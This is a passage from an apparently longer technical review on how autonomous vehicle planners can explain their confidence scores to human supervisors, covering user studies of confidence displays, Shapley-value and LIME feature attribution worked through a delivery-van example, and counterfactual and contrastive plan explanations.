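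Participants drove more of the way themselves when the robot's label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was one of the three better labels. The paper reports no clear differences within either group, so people may have treated the five labels as roughly two, one meaning "drive it yourself" and the other "let it drive." Two labels are enough for a choice with a single break-even point, provided the boundary between them is at that point.

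Participants followed the labels even when they were random, taking over from the robot after a "very bad" and leaving it alone after a "very good". This was understandable, because most of the map was dark at the start and the label was nearly all they knew about the ground ahead. Each set of tasks under one condition also had only four tasks, which gave them little chance to discover that the labels were worthless.

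Some participants kept using automatic control after a poor report, though much less than after a good one. Conlon and colleagues suggest investigating whether people are biased towards the automation. They may be right, but the bonus scheme offers a more ordinary explanation. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for hitting a crater, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Driving a 30-move trip entirely by hand therefore used up 3 points, so even someone certain of driving safely would benefit only if the robot's risk of failure was above 60 per cent. Taking over for just the ten worst moves used up 1 point, which was worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 20 per cent. A participant who read "bad", let the robot cross the easy ground and took over near the craters was therefore using the report rather well.

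### When the score changes during the task

In both experiments, the report came before the trip, so it could go out of date, as the van's 0.8 did when the bridge closed. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* addresses this by reassessing the plan whenever the surprise index drops too low. The paper tests the method mainly on robots and includes a small demonstration of how a supervisor might use the new report.

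McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice can make an aircraft stall, meaning its wings or tail no longer produce the lift it needs. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like a real cockpit. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other half saw its continually updated confidence.

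The pilots who saw updated confidence scores had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

This result is more convincing because the pilots in the comparison group knew the system's average reliability, which is about as much as a supervisor learns from a planner that gives every run 0.8. The other group's advantage came from discrimination, in the sense used earlier: they knew *when* the system was likely to be wrong.

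Unlike a supervisor with a van, the pilots were flying the aircraft themselves, and the system advised them on a hazard instead of choosing their route. But they were experienced and doing something close to their own job, and they could check the advice against their instruments and the motion of the simulator. They used both kinds of evidence when they reversed a response that wasn't working.

### Drivers and very small risks

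For a safety driver, the break-even point is close to 100 per cent confidence. Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, and that taking the wheel in time prevents the collision. She should then take over whenever the risk is above 1 in 10,000, or equivalently when the planner's confidence is below 99.99 per cent. A dashboard that rounds to whole percentages will show 100 both just above and just below that threshold. Twenty-five simulations, the number used for each of the drone's scores, are also too few to tell which side of it the risk is on.

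A confidence display may still help a driver by prompting her to look up, or to put her hands on the wheel before a difficult junction. Both actions take little effort, so even a rough signal can justify them. To test this, researchers need to measure what drivers do as well as what they think. Low detection percentages made participants in *Uncertainty on Display* doubt the vehicle's decisions, but drivers who doubt a vehicle may still not take over at the right moment.

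*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) collected both behavioral data and self-reports. Its online participants supervised a simulated car with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible. The researchers recorded when people took over, and asked them after each intersection how much they trusted the car and how reliable they thought it was. They varied visibility and the automation's reliability and transparency between participants. Varying visibility is particularly useful because a confidence display might help in fog, where the driver can't see the hazard, but only distract her on a clear day.

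### What else did people have to go on?

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss directly varied the quality of people's own evidence. Forty-one students looked at simulated radar images for one second each. After each image, an automated aid showed its confidence that an enemy target was present, as 75, 50 or 25 per cent, and the students then answered whether there was one. The scores were accurate, in that targets were present in the stated percentage of images. This was a perception task with no plan to approve, but it shows how people combine a score with what they can see.

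Participants followed the confidence score closely. With clear images, they reported a target in about 18 of 24 trials at 75 per cent confidence, 13 at 50 per cent and 8 at 25 per cent. At 75 per cent, 18 of the 24 images did contain a target, so the number of reports was about right, but some of those reports were for the wrong images. Participants reported a target in 63 per cent of the six empty images. Based on the published averages, they got about 17 of the 24 answers right, whereas answering "target" every time would have got 18.

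The students did much worse with poor images and 25 per cent confidence. The averages imply about 13 correct answers out of 24, whereas answering "no target" every time would again have got 18. If a missed target and a false alarm are equally bad, someone who can see almost nothing should answer "no target" whenever the confidence score is below 50 per cent. The students still reported a target about 40 per cent of the time. They seem to have treated the score as a rough guide to how often to say yes, which doesn't maximise correct answers.

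Spain and Bliss treat the rise in false alarms at high confidence as a drawback of showing the score. But even a sensible operator would produce some of that rise. When targets are common, it is reasonable to report one on weaker evidence, so operators will wrongly report targets in a larger share of the empty images.

The aid's reputation also affected people's answers when the images were poor. Some students used an aid called "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR", described as highly advanced, and others used "CONTRAST DETECTOR", described as obsolete, but both aids showed the same confidence figures. The description made no significant difference with clear images. With poor ones, students reported a target in about 20 of 24 trials when the "advanced" aid showed 75 per cent confidence, and in 18 when the "obsolete" one did. A remote operator with a bad video link is much like the students with poor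 images, so the vehicle's reputation could influence how she interprets its score.

The robot's dark map left participants even less to judge by. An experiment like that works well for testing whether people will act on a score and how much they lose if it is wrong. It can't show whether they would notice the error, because they had so little to compare the score with. The dispatch study is somewhere in between, because its participants could see the road network but couldn't easily work out from it how a chase across 20 junctions would end.

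A working operator usually knows more than an online participant, as the clinic's supervisor did about the bridge. That knowledge may help her catch a false score the participant would have accepted, but it may also lead her to overrule a correct one.

Experience affects how well people overrule a machine, and people don't always judge their own skill accurately. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novices, intermediates and experts who supervised an exploring robot and could intervene. On average, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0, experts at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2. Yet the novices intervened less effectively than the experienced participants, and in some scenarios the robot did better when left alone. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings, including five experts, so the averages are rough. The gap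 between the novices' confidence and their results is still a reason to be cautious when a new supervisor feels sure that the score is wrong.

Online samples contain many such novices. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) examines how people interpret a robot's stated success rate. Of the 101 people in the online part of the study, 74 had little or no experience with robots. The questionnaire first checked that participants had read the rate correctly, then asked whether they had enough information to judge the robot's ability. Someone can easily read the rate correctly and still say they need more information to judge the robot.

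An experiment closer to the clinic's problem would use trained supervisors and, on some runs, give them a fact the planner lacks, such as the bridge closure. On other runs, the planner would already have the fact. The researchers could then count how often supervisors overrule the score correctly and how often they do so wrongly.

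## Which conditions lowered the score?

On a morning with fog and roadworks, the clinic van's planner reports a confidence of 0.45. The supervisor wants to know how much each condition lowered the score. Feature attribution answers this by dividing the score among the conditions, or features, that produced it. Suppose the planner scores the same trip under all four combinations:

| Conditions | Confidence |
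|---|---|
| Clear air, no roadworks | 0.90 |
| Fog only | 0.80 |
| Roadworks only | 0.75 |
| Fog and roadworks | 0.45 |

Fog and roadworks together lower the score by 0.45. Fog lowers it by 0.10 without roadworks and by 0.30 with them, perhaps because the van has to merge into a lane it can barely see. Both figures are correct, so the usual solution is to average them, which makes fog's share of the fall (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. Roadworks lower the score by 0.15 without fog and by 0.35 with it, so their share is (0.15 + 0.35)/2 = 0.25. The two shares add up to 0.45.

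These averages are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide credit for a joint result. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can alone, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with 2 seats.

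With more conditions, imagine adding them to a clear day one at a time, in every possible order. A condition's Shapley value is the average change in the score when its turn comes:

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S that leaves out condition i, of
[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score when only the conditions in S are present, |S| is the number of conditions in S, and n is the total number of conditions. (4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.) The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the n conditions in which exactly those in S come before i. With two conditions, the fraction is always one half. For fog the formula gives −0.20, which is negative because fog lowers the score.

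Shapley values are the only shares that obey four rules. The shares add up to the whole change in the score. Two conditions that make the same difference in every combination get the same share. A condition that never makes a difference gets nothing, as does a condition missing from the world model. If a score is a weighted sum of two others, each condition's share for that score is the same weighted sum of its shares for the other two.

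### Attributing the right number

The formula works on any number a planner produces, so designers have to pick the one the operator is asking about. In another example from Beechey and colleagues, a vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction it turns right, although the route to the left is just as long. The direction and the distance get equal credit for the turn. They get no credit for the reward the vehicle later earns, because either turn would have earned the same. But each lowers the predicted reward by 0.25, because the vehicle sees this sign only when it is still far from its destination.

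A confidence score is a prediction, so it should be explained in the same way as the predicted reward. If an operator asks why confidence is low, a list of reasons for turning right doesn't answer the question.

*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the score chosen for v determines which aspect of uncertainty the shares explain. If v is the van's chance of arriving on time, fog's share is a share of that chance. If v is the margin version of outcome assessment, the share also reflects how late the late runs are. If a planner gives every trip a score of 0.7, every condition gets a share of zero.

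Designers also have to decide whether the planner may choose a new route for each row of the table. If it keeps the same route, the shares explain this plan. If it can replan, they explain how hard the delivery is, and roadworks the van can easily avoid get a small share.

### LIME and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied Shapley values to the predictions of machine-learning models and called the method SHAP. The main alternative is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME switches conditions off at random, gets a score for each altered trip, and gives more weight to trips that resemble the real one. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each condition adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Those amounts are the explanation, and designers can limit their number to what the user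 can take in.

For the van, suppose a trip with one condition switched off counts half as much as the real trip, and a trip with both switched off counts a quarter. The best-fitting formula then subtracts 0.23 for fog and 0.28 for roadworks, a total of about 0.52, which is more than the actual fall. If the weights are a tenth and a hundredth instead, the amounts subtracted rise to 0.28 and 0.33, and the formula puts confidence on a clear day at 1.07, which is impossible for a probability.

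*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two ways to avoid scores below 0 or above 1. Designers can fit the formula to the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), or pass its output through a curve that stays between 0 and 1. Both make it harder to see how much each condition lowered the score. For example, subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.27, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.87.

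Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's procedure gives Shapley values under one particular choice of weights. Those weights make the formula match the scores for the real trip and the starting point exactly, and the van's amounts are again 0.20 and 0.25. LIME's usual weights, which are rules of thumb, make it describe how the score behaves near the present conditions. SHAP accounts for the whole fall from the starting point, which is probably what a supervisor expects from a list of causes next to a score.

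### The cost of many scores

Each confidence score for the simulated drone described earlier took 25 simulations, or about 47 seconds. At that speed, the four scores in the fog-and-roadworks table would take three minutes. Each further condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions would need 1,024 scores and more than 13 hours. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating the shares exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of conditions grows. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates the shares from a sample of the combinations.

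LIME's running time is the number of samples multiplied by the time each score takes. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 samples took under three seconds for a fast model on a laptop. Computing the drone's scores for 5,000 samples would take about 65 hours.

Designers often save time by fitting a surrogate, a fast model that imitates the slow one. They train it on past trips to predict the planner's score from the conditions, then calculate shares for the surrogate. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a neural network to predict the shares directly for any situation. The predicted shares don't quite add up to the correct total, so a final step spreads the discrepancy equally over all the features. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual shares are right.

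A surrogate can also predict the scores well from conditions that the planner doesn't use. Suppose the van's planner uses data on traffic but not rain, and traffic is nearly always heavy when it rains. A surrogate could learn to predict the score from rain. The screen would then attribute a low score to rain, and a supervisor who waited for dry weather might send the van into equally heavy traffic.

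In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues built a decision tree, a series of simple questions, as a surrogate for the software of uncrewed surface vessels. The tree used five inputs to predict which of six behaviours a vessel was carrying out. It was right about 90 per cent of the time in simulation and 99 per cent in a trial on the Charles River in Boston, though one of the six behaviours did not occur in the trial.

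In one of the four scenes the paper illustrates, the explanation was false. The vessel had already started a survey, but the input describing its progress didn't reflect this. The tree had used that input and two others, but SHAP attributed the tree's prediction to the vessel's current objective alone. An operator who saw only the SHAP shares could not have told from them where the mistake came from.

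Designers can test a surrogate by running the real planner on cases that separate the conditions, such as heavy traffic on a dry day. They should also use trips that the surrogate hasn't seen. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses SHAP values to explain predictions of AI agents' success, and calculates them only for runs left out of training so that they don't reflect memorised data. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how closely LIME's formula fits the model and showing the user the result.

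Designers can avoid the problem if the score is simple enough. *GroundControl* (2026) estimates the risk that a navigating AI agent will fail by adding five measurements with fixed weights. Slow progress towards the goal counts for 25 per cent, for example, and back-and-forth movement for 10 per cent. Anyone can read each measurement's contribution from the sum. But the measurements are mostly symptoms. They show that the agent is wandering, and the operator still has to work out whether fog is the cause.

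### Compared with what?

The shares of 0.20 and 0.25 measure the fall from the score on a clear day without roadworks. SHAP normally starts from the average score instead. Suppose half of all days have fog and half have roadworks, independently of each other. The average score is then 0.725, fog's share of the fall is 0.125 and roadworks' share is 0.15. If the roadworks have been there for months and the starting point is a clear day with roadworks, fog accounts for the whole fall of 0.30.

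These answers are all correct, but a supervisor who assumes a different baseline will misread them. The screen should state the baseline, for example "compared with a clear day and open roads". For a dispatcher, a normal day on the same route may be a more useful baseline than perfect conditions, which rarely occur.

### Conditions that come together

Fog and roadworks can occur separately, so every row of the table describes a possible day. Snow and temperature are harder to separate because snow needs cold weather. To find snow's share, some methods keep the snow and pick a temperature at random from past trips. This can produce a snowstorm at 25°C, and the planner's score for such a day means very little.

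The alternative is to use only temperatures that occur with snow. This avoids impossible days, but it can give a share to a condition the planner never uses, only because that condition tends to occur with one it does use. In the road-sign example, the arrow's direction gets its share of the predicted reward this way.

Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Beechey and colleagues mainly use realistic combinations, since a planner's response to an impossible situation is hard to interpret. Others prefer the random method because it always gives a share of zero to a condition the planner doesn't use, which is an advantage when checking whether the explanation is faithful to the planner. For a supervisor's screen, it may be simplest to give a single share to conditions that nearly always occur together, such as "snow and ice".

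### Noise and combined effects

Each score in the table is an estimate. If each comes from 25 simulations, fog's share could easily fall anywhere between 0.04 and 0.36, and fog would appear to be a bigger cause than roadworks more than a quarter of the time. A supervisor who refreshed the screen might see the order reverse although nothing on the road had changed. With 400 simulations per score, the range for fog narrows to between 0.16 and 0.24. Using the same simulated traffic for all four scores also helps, because much of the random variation then cancels out.

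LIME adds more noise by picking its altered trips at random. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users shouldn't overlook the uncertainty this sampling creates. One remedy is to report a range with each share. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) does this for one class of statistical model by calculating an average and a spread for every Shapley value.

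The shares don't show how conditions interact, and running more simulations won't change that. Fog alone lowers the score by 0.10 and roadworks alone lower it by 0.15, but when both occur, the score drops by an additional 0.20. The Shapley formula splits this extra drop equally between the two conditions. A different planner, for which fog always lowers the score by 0.20 and roadworks always lower it by 0.25, would produce exactly the same shares. So fog's share doesn't predict how much the score would rise if the fog lifted.

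*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that divides combined effects in proportion to each condition's importance. For the van, it would give fog 0.18 and roadworks 0.27. Showing the combined effect separately is clearer, as in "fog 0.10, roadworks 0.15, both together a further 0.20". Ten conditions make 45 possible pairs, so a screen could show only the largest combined effects.

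### What researchers have tried on vehicles

Most published attribution for vehicles explains what the vehicle does. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of the field, covers one method that uses a modified form of SHAP to explain a model of lane-change decisions. The shares SHAP assigned to the model's inputs made sense as driving behaviour, but the review found that the benefits for human understanding were "not substantiated". Of the ten surrogate methods in the review's table, none of the three that use SHAP had a user study, while four of the other seven did.

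Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that SHAP's explanations can be inconsistent with those from other attribution methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists developers as the audience for the SHAP studies in its table. A developer can take hours to find out why two methods disagree, but an operator can't do that during a mission.

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use attribution as a warning signal. They hide parts of a vehicle's six camera images and measure how far the planned path moves. They use the resulting pattern, such as heavy reliance on one camera, to predict whether the path would hit something in recorded traffic. The pattern averaged 0.77 across three planners on the measure of discrimination described earlier, where 0.5 is chance. Simple facts about the scene, such as the number of visible objects,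 reached between 0.55 and 0.64. This gives operators a new risk score, but they would still need an explanation of what lowered or raised it.

Very little published work traces a planner's own confidence to the conditions that affected it. *UNCAP* (2025) comes close. Its vehicles share observations, and each one calculates how much a neighbour's message raises or lowers its confidence in its plan. The vehicle uses this calculation to filter out messages that don't raise its confidence, and the result isn't meant for an operator. The confidence is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to its own plan, which may differ from the plan's chance of success.

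Other researchers look for conditions that predict success or failure. In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) fitted a decision tree to runs of a simulated agent trying to reach a goal while an adversary chased it. The tree predicted the outcome correctly 87 per cent of the time from the starting positions alone. But when successes and failures counted equally, its accuracy was only 66 per cent, against 50 for guessing, so it was much worse at recognising the rarer outcome. A tree trained on runs generated by the agent's world model did almost as well, at 86 and 63 per cent. This suggests a planner could produce such explanations before a trip.

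*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a system that monitors a neural network as it estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The system reports to an operator and can warn that darkness may cause errors. Its estimates of the network's performance scored 99 per cent for accuracy when it could use all the detail, but 80 per cent when it had to summarise them using a few combinations of conditions, though such a summary may be easier to read.

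Wintel and colleagues looked for causes by hand, inspecting recordings of the 100 moments when their planner's candidate trajectories differed most in speed. In 83 of them, the vehicle was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. They found no clear source of the uncertainty in the other 17. SHAP would have produced a full set of shares for those 17 as well, because its shares always add up to the total.

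## What would have changed the score?

The supervisor may know that the van's confidence has fallen to 0.45, with fog accounting for 0.20 of the fall and roadworks for 0.25, but she still has to decide what to do. She might ask what would need to change for the score to be high enough to send the van. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the conditions, the task or the plan that would change the score. If she expected the van to take the ring road, she might instead ask why the planner's route scores better. A contrastive explanation compares the plan with the alternative she had in mind.

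### The smallest change that is enough

With the first set of prices given earlier, she should send the van when its confidence is above 0.70. The four scores for fog and roadworks show which changes would raise its confidence above that threshold.

| Change | New score | Gain | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog clears | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Roadworks go | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

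Either change alone is enough. Removing the roadworks adds 0.35 to the score, although their share of the fall was only 0.25. Both figures are correct. The van is in fog today, where the roadworks lower the score by 0.35. In clear air they would lower it by 0.15. Their share is the average of these two effects, which is useful for dividing up the fall but doesn't describe today's situation.

The difference between shares and gains can change her decision. If she added the shares to today's score, she would expect 0.65 without the fog and exactly 0.70 without the roadworks. Neither is above the line, so she would wrongly conclude that no single change could lift the score above it. The gains, however, can't be added together to get the whole fall of 0.45. They total 0.65 because both include the same extra 0.20 that fog and roadworks take off the score when they occur together.

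For the load of blood, which had a threshold of 0.85, both conditions have to be removed to change the outcome. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) looks for sets like this in failed runs of autonomous systems. Each set contains the fewest elements that have to change for the outcome to change.

With more conditions, software has to search for the change. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, give a formula for doing this with a confidence score. To raise the score, it looks for the altered conditions x′ that minimise

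distance(x, x′) + |U(x′) − T|, subject to U(x′) > T

where x is the present conditions, U is the confidence score and T is the threshold. The distance adds up all the changes, after dividing each by how much that condition usually varies. If departure times typically vary by 30 minutes and loads by 50 kilograms, leaving an hour later counts as 2 and taking off 50 kilograms counts as 1.

The second term favours changes that only just pass the threshold. If clearing the fog and removing the roadworks count as equally large changes, the formula picks clearing the fog, because the resulting score of 0.75 is closer to the 0.70 threshold than the 0.80 from removing the roadworks. Most supervisors would probably prefer the larger margin.

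Le and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on 180 online participants, using models that predicted people's incomes or whether employees would quit. Participants had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about. Those who saw counterfactuals did better, and trusted the model more, than those who saw none. However, the comparison favored the first group, because the second saw no confidence scores at all. The study didn't test whether the explanations improved people's decisions.

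Participants also read too much into the examples. In the employee study, some explanations showed categories, such as job level, as numbers. Most wrong answers about categories came from assuming that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. A supervisor could make the same mistake with fog and expect half the improvement in confidence when half the fog has lifted.

### Changing the task

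The supervisor may be able to move the deadline, even though she can't clear the fog. A new deadline is usually the counterfactual that takes the least computation. As long as the van keeps to the same route, its simulated arrival times don't depend on the deadline, so the software can reuse them and count how many meet the new one. If 71 of 100 simulated runs arrive within 68 minutes, a 68-minute deadline gives a score of 0.71, and she can ring the clinic to ask for the eight extra minutes.

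*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) presents a general method for searching for the smallest change to the planning problem itself that makes a plan with the desired properties possible. For an electric van, that change might be a later deadline or a charger at the clinic.

Changing the planner's policy can also change the score. *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy that fails too often and finds the smallest change that brings the probability of failure under a limit. In one example, an impatient loan applicant has a 41 per cent chance of being rejected. This falls to 20 per cent if the applicant changes one decision and resubmits 86 per cent of the time, instead of 30, when the bank sends the application back for rework. Advice in that form is awkward for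 one vehicle on a single trip, because at each junction the vehicle either turns left or doesn't.

### Why not the plan the operator expected?

People who look at a plan mostly ask contrastive questions, which are about why the planner made one choice rather than another. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. About 90 per cent were contrastive. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all.

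*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes XAI-Plan, a system that lets users test alternatives to a planner's choices. The user selects an action in the plan, and the system lists the other actions possible at that point. When the user picks one, the planner makes a new plan that includes it, and the system compares the costs of the two plans. The user can then question the new plan in the same way.

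The difficult step is making the new plan, and XAI-Plan has four ways to do it:

- plan onwards from just after the user's action, without allowing the planner to undo it;
- plan again from the start, with the action required somewhere;
- plan again from the start, with the action required within a time window;
- plan the part after the action first, then plan a new beginning that leads up to it.

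In the paper's example, two trucks deliver two packages to different places in 62 units of time. The user wants to keep one truck in reserve, so she asks for both packages to go on the first truck. When the planner starts again with that loading action required, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. Adding a time window gives the same plan. Planning onwards from the user's action puts both packages on one truck, but the deliveries take 104 units, so keeping a truck in reserve adds 42 units.

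In a second version, one of the drivers starts out a long walk away. Planning onwards from the user's action keeps that walk, because it comes earlier in the plan, so the one-truck plan takes 186 time units even though the driver is no longer needed. Replanning the part before the action removes the walk and brings the time back to 104. A user who saw only the 186 would reject a reasonable idea because of an unnecessary walk. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) similarly warns that the new plan may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the question.

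XAI-Plan compares plans on measures such as time. To explain a confidence score, the software would also have to simulate both plans and judge them against the same deadline. The operator's plan might score higher. A planner that minimises average travel time will choose a route that averages 50 minutes and is late one time in five over a ring road that averages 55 minutes and is never late, even though the first route's confidence score would be 0.8 and the ring road's would be 1.

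Borgo and colleagues left a user study to future work. Krarup and colleagues later built a fuller system in which each question adds a restriction to the planning problem. They report that its users quickly reached the plans they wanted. In their speed tests, they allowed three minutes of planning for most problems and six for the hardest.

### Does comparing plans help people judge them?

An operator may suspect that a plan is wrong without having an alternative in mind. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) have the software find alternatives. Their delivery robot weighs travel time against collisions and intrusion into private areas. For each of these three objectives, the software looks for a plan that does better on it while making the best available trade-off between the other two. It then shows what the robot would gain and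 lose by switching.

The experiment gave each participant a set of priorities as prices, such as one dollar for every second of travel. Participants then judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and about half also saw the alternatives. The odds of a correct answer were about 3.8 times higher for those who saw the alternatives, based on 297 answers from 99 people.

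When the robot's priorities differed from the participant's, the published estimates imply that a typical participant was right about 44 per cent of the time without the alternatives and 75 per cent with them. When the priorities matched, the figures were about 68 and 89 per cent. In both cases, the alternatives made the odds of being right about 3.8 times as high, which is not the same as being right 3.8 times as often. Participants were about as confident in their answers whether or not the priorities matched, so without the alternatives they didn't notice how much harder the task was when the priorities differed.

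This is better evidence than a rating of trust, because participants had to make a judgement that could be wrong. But it covers only errors in the robot's objectives, which the alternatives could reveal. The forecasts of travel time and collisions were correct by design, and a supervisor who doubts a confidence score often doubts those forecasts.

### When the vehicle can't see what it is looking for

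A search drone's planner doesn't know where the missing person is, so it assigns a probability to each possible location and updates these probabilities as the drone observes more. Engineers call such a task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) let the drone's user draw the path she expected. The software turns her path into a list of moves and computes how often those moves, and the planner's policy, would lead to each outcome that matters across all the places where the target could be.

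In the first case, finding the target is worth 500 points and visiting a square of interest is worth 3. The drone finds the target in a far corner. Knowing this, the user draws a path that passes the square of interest and goes straight to the corner. On this run, her path would have earned 334 points, while the drone earned 270.

| Expected outcome | Planner's policy | User's path |
|---|---|---|
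| Finds the target | 0.731 | 0.296 |
| Visits the square of interest | 0.036 | 0.684 |

The user's path looked good only once the target's location was known. Before that, the policy was a much better choice, with an expected reward of about 366 points, compared with 150 for the user's path.

The outcome figures give less weight to later finds, so they aren't plain probabilities. Judging from the published numbers, the user's path crosses 9 of 25 squares, so its actual chance of finding the target is 36 per cent.

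In the second case, the user asks why the drone didn't visit a more valuable square. The drone doesn't have enough battery to get there, so the software cuts her path off at the point where the drone would have to turn back and compares what remains with the policy. The policy again does better at finding the target, by 0.550 to 0.241. This explanation is probably more useful to an operator than the first, because she may be able to change the battery limit.

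The comparison is a little unfair to the user because the planner's policy reacts to what the drone detects, while her path is a fixed list of moves. A real operator would turn towards a promising signal, so part of the gap comes from how the software represents her idea. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this. They wrote the example explanations themselves and did no user study.

It is harder to tell, after a trip, whether a different choice would have made that particular run go better. Suppose the van has a 0.8 chance of being on time on either of two routes, takes the first and arrives late. The second route would have been fine if a crash on the first caused the delay, but not if heavy rain slowed the whole city. Both explanations are consistent with the two scores of 0.8, so from the scores alone, the chance that the second route would have worked could be anything from 0 to 100 per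 cent.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) narrows that range with assumptions about how outcomes are related. It then looks for the fewest changed actions that would have been enough under every model the data allow. In one simulated run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most paths, but reaching the goal took two changes. A common method that assumes a single causal model often underestimated how many changes were needed.

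### When the planner finds no plan

Sometimes the planner fails and there is no plan to score. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) explain why the software that works out a robot's exact movements fails. They used a simulated household robot with an arm, but a vehicle's trajectory planner can fail for the same reasons.

One method removes or relaxes the planner's constraints in different combinations until the planner finds a solution. Three constraints give eight combinations. When the robot couldn't reach a tap, the explanation was that the task would be possible without the speed limit on its movements and with the target moved 0.15 metres. That solution still obeyed the rule against collisions.

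Two other methods change how the planner searches. Some planners work by improving an initial guess and can get stuck if that guess is poor, so one method tries random guesses until the planner succeeds. The other gives the planner more time. In one example, a user asks why the robot didn't pass a table on the left. The planner had 10 seconds to search and would have found such a path with 30. An operator can fix this kind of solver quality problem by letting the planner search longer.

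If the user draws a path that the robot can't follow, the software finds the nearest feasible path, asks whether that is what she meant, and compares the costs.

Brandão and colleagues showed the four examples to 29 roboticists, whose median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every type of explanation, compared with 4 for the reasons that ordinary planners report when they fail. The roboticists were comparing worked examples with their general experience of other software, and none had to operate a robot. Some of their criticisms were more informative than the ratings. Three said that the planner should try several initial guesses by default, which would make the explanation about initial guesses unnecessary. Three others wanted to know why the path on the left took longer to find.

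### Four ways to get a poor answer

A low score usually has several valid counterfactuals. Fog and roadworks already give two, and a later deadline gives a third. Showing only the smallest change relies on a definition of "small" that the operator may not share. Kobialka and colleagues' method can generate several policies that stay close to the original but differ from one another. A supervisor would probably find two or three different kinds of change more useful than ten departure times.

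The change also has to be one that somebody can make. An explanation such as "if there were no fog" helps the operator only if she can wait for the fog to lift, and waiting changes other things. By eleven o'clock the fog may be gone and the traffic worse. The software should therefore score a departure at eleven, under all the conditions it expects then, instead of rescoring the present trip without fog.

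Computing the answer takes time, and a rushed answer is less reliable. As with feature attribution, every change the software checks needs its own batch of simulations, and an alternative plan also requires new planning. Kobialka and colleagues' search took about a second on average for models of loan applications, but on their largest models it ran out of time in every case that wasn't trivial or impossible.

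Estimates based on few simulations create a different problem. Suppose ten possible changes would each raise the van's true chance to 0.65, still below the 0.70 threshold. With 25 simulations each, any one of them has about a 31 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold by luck, and there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. A search for a change that passes will therefore tend to find the lucky ones. A simple remedy is to simulate the chosen change again with new random events.

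The most serious weakness is that the planner scores the alternative using the same world model. Suppose its map doesn't show that the bridge has closed. The supervisor suggests a route that avoids the bridge, and the screen shows 0.8 for the original route and 0.6 for hers. The comparison may lead her to drop a correct objection. Krarup and colleagues check every alternative plan against the original model, which ensures that the plan is valid in that model but can't show that the model is out of date.

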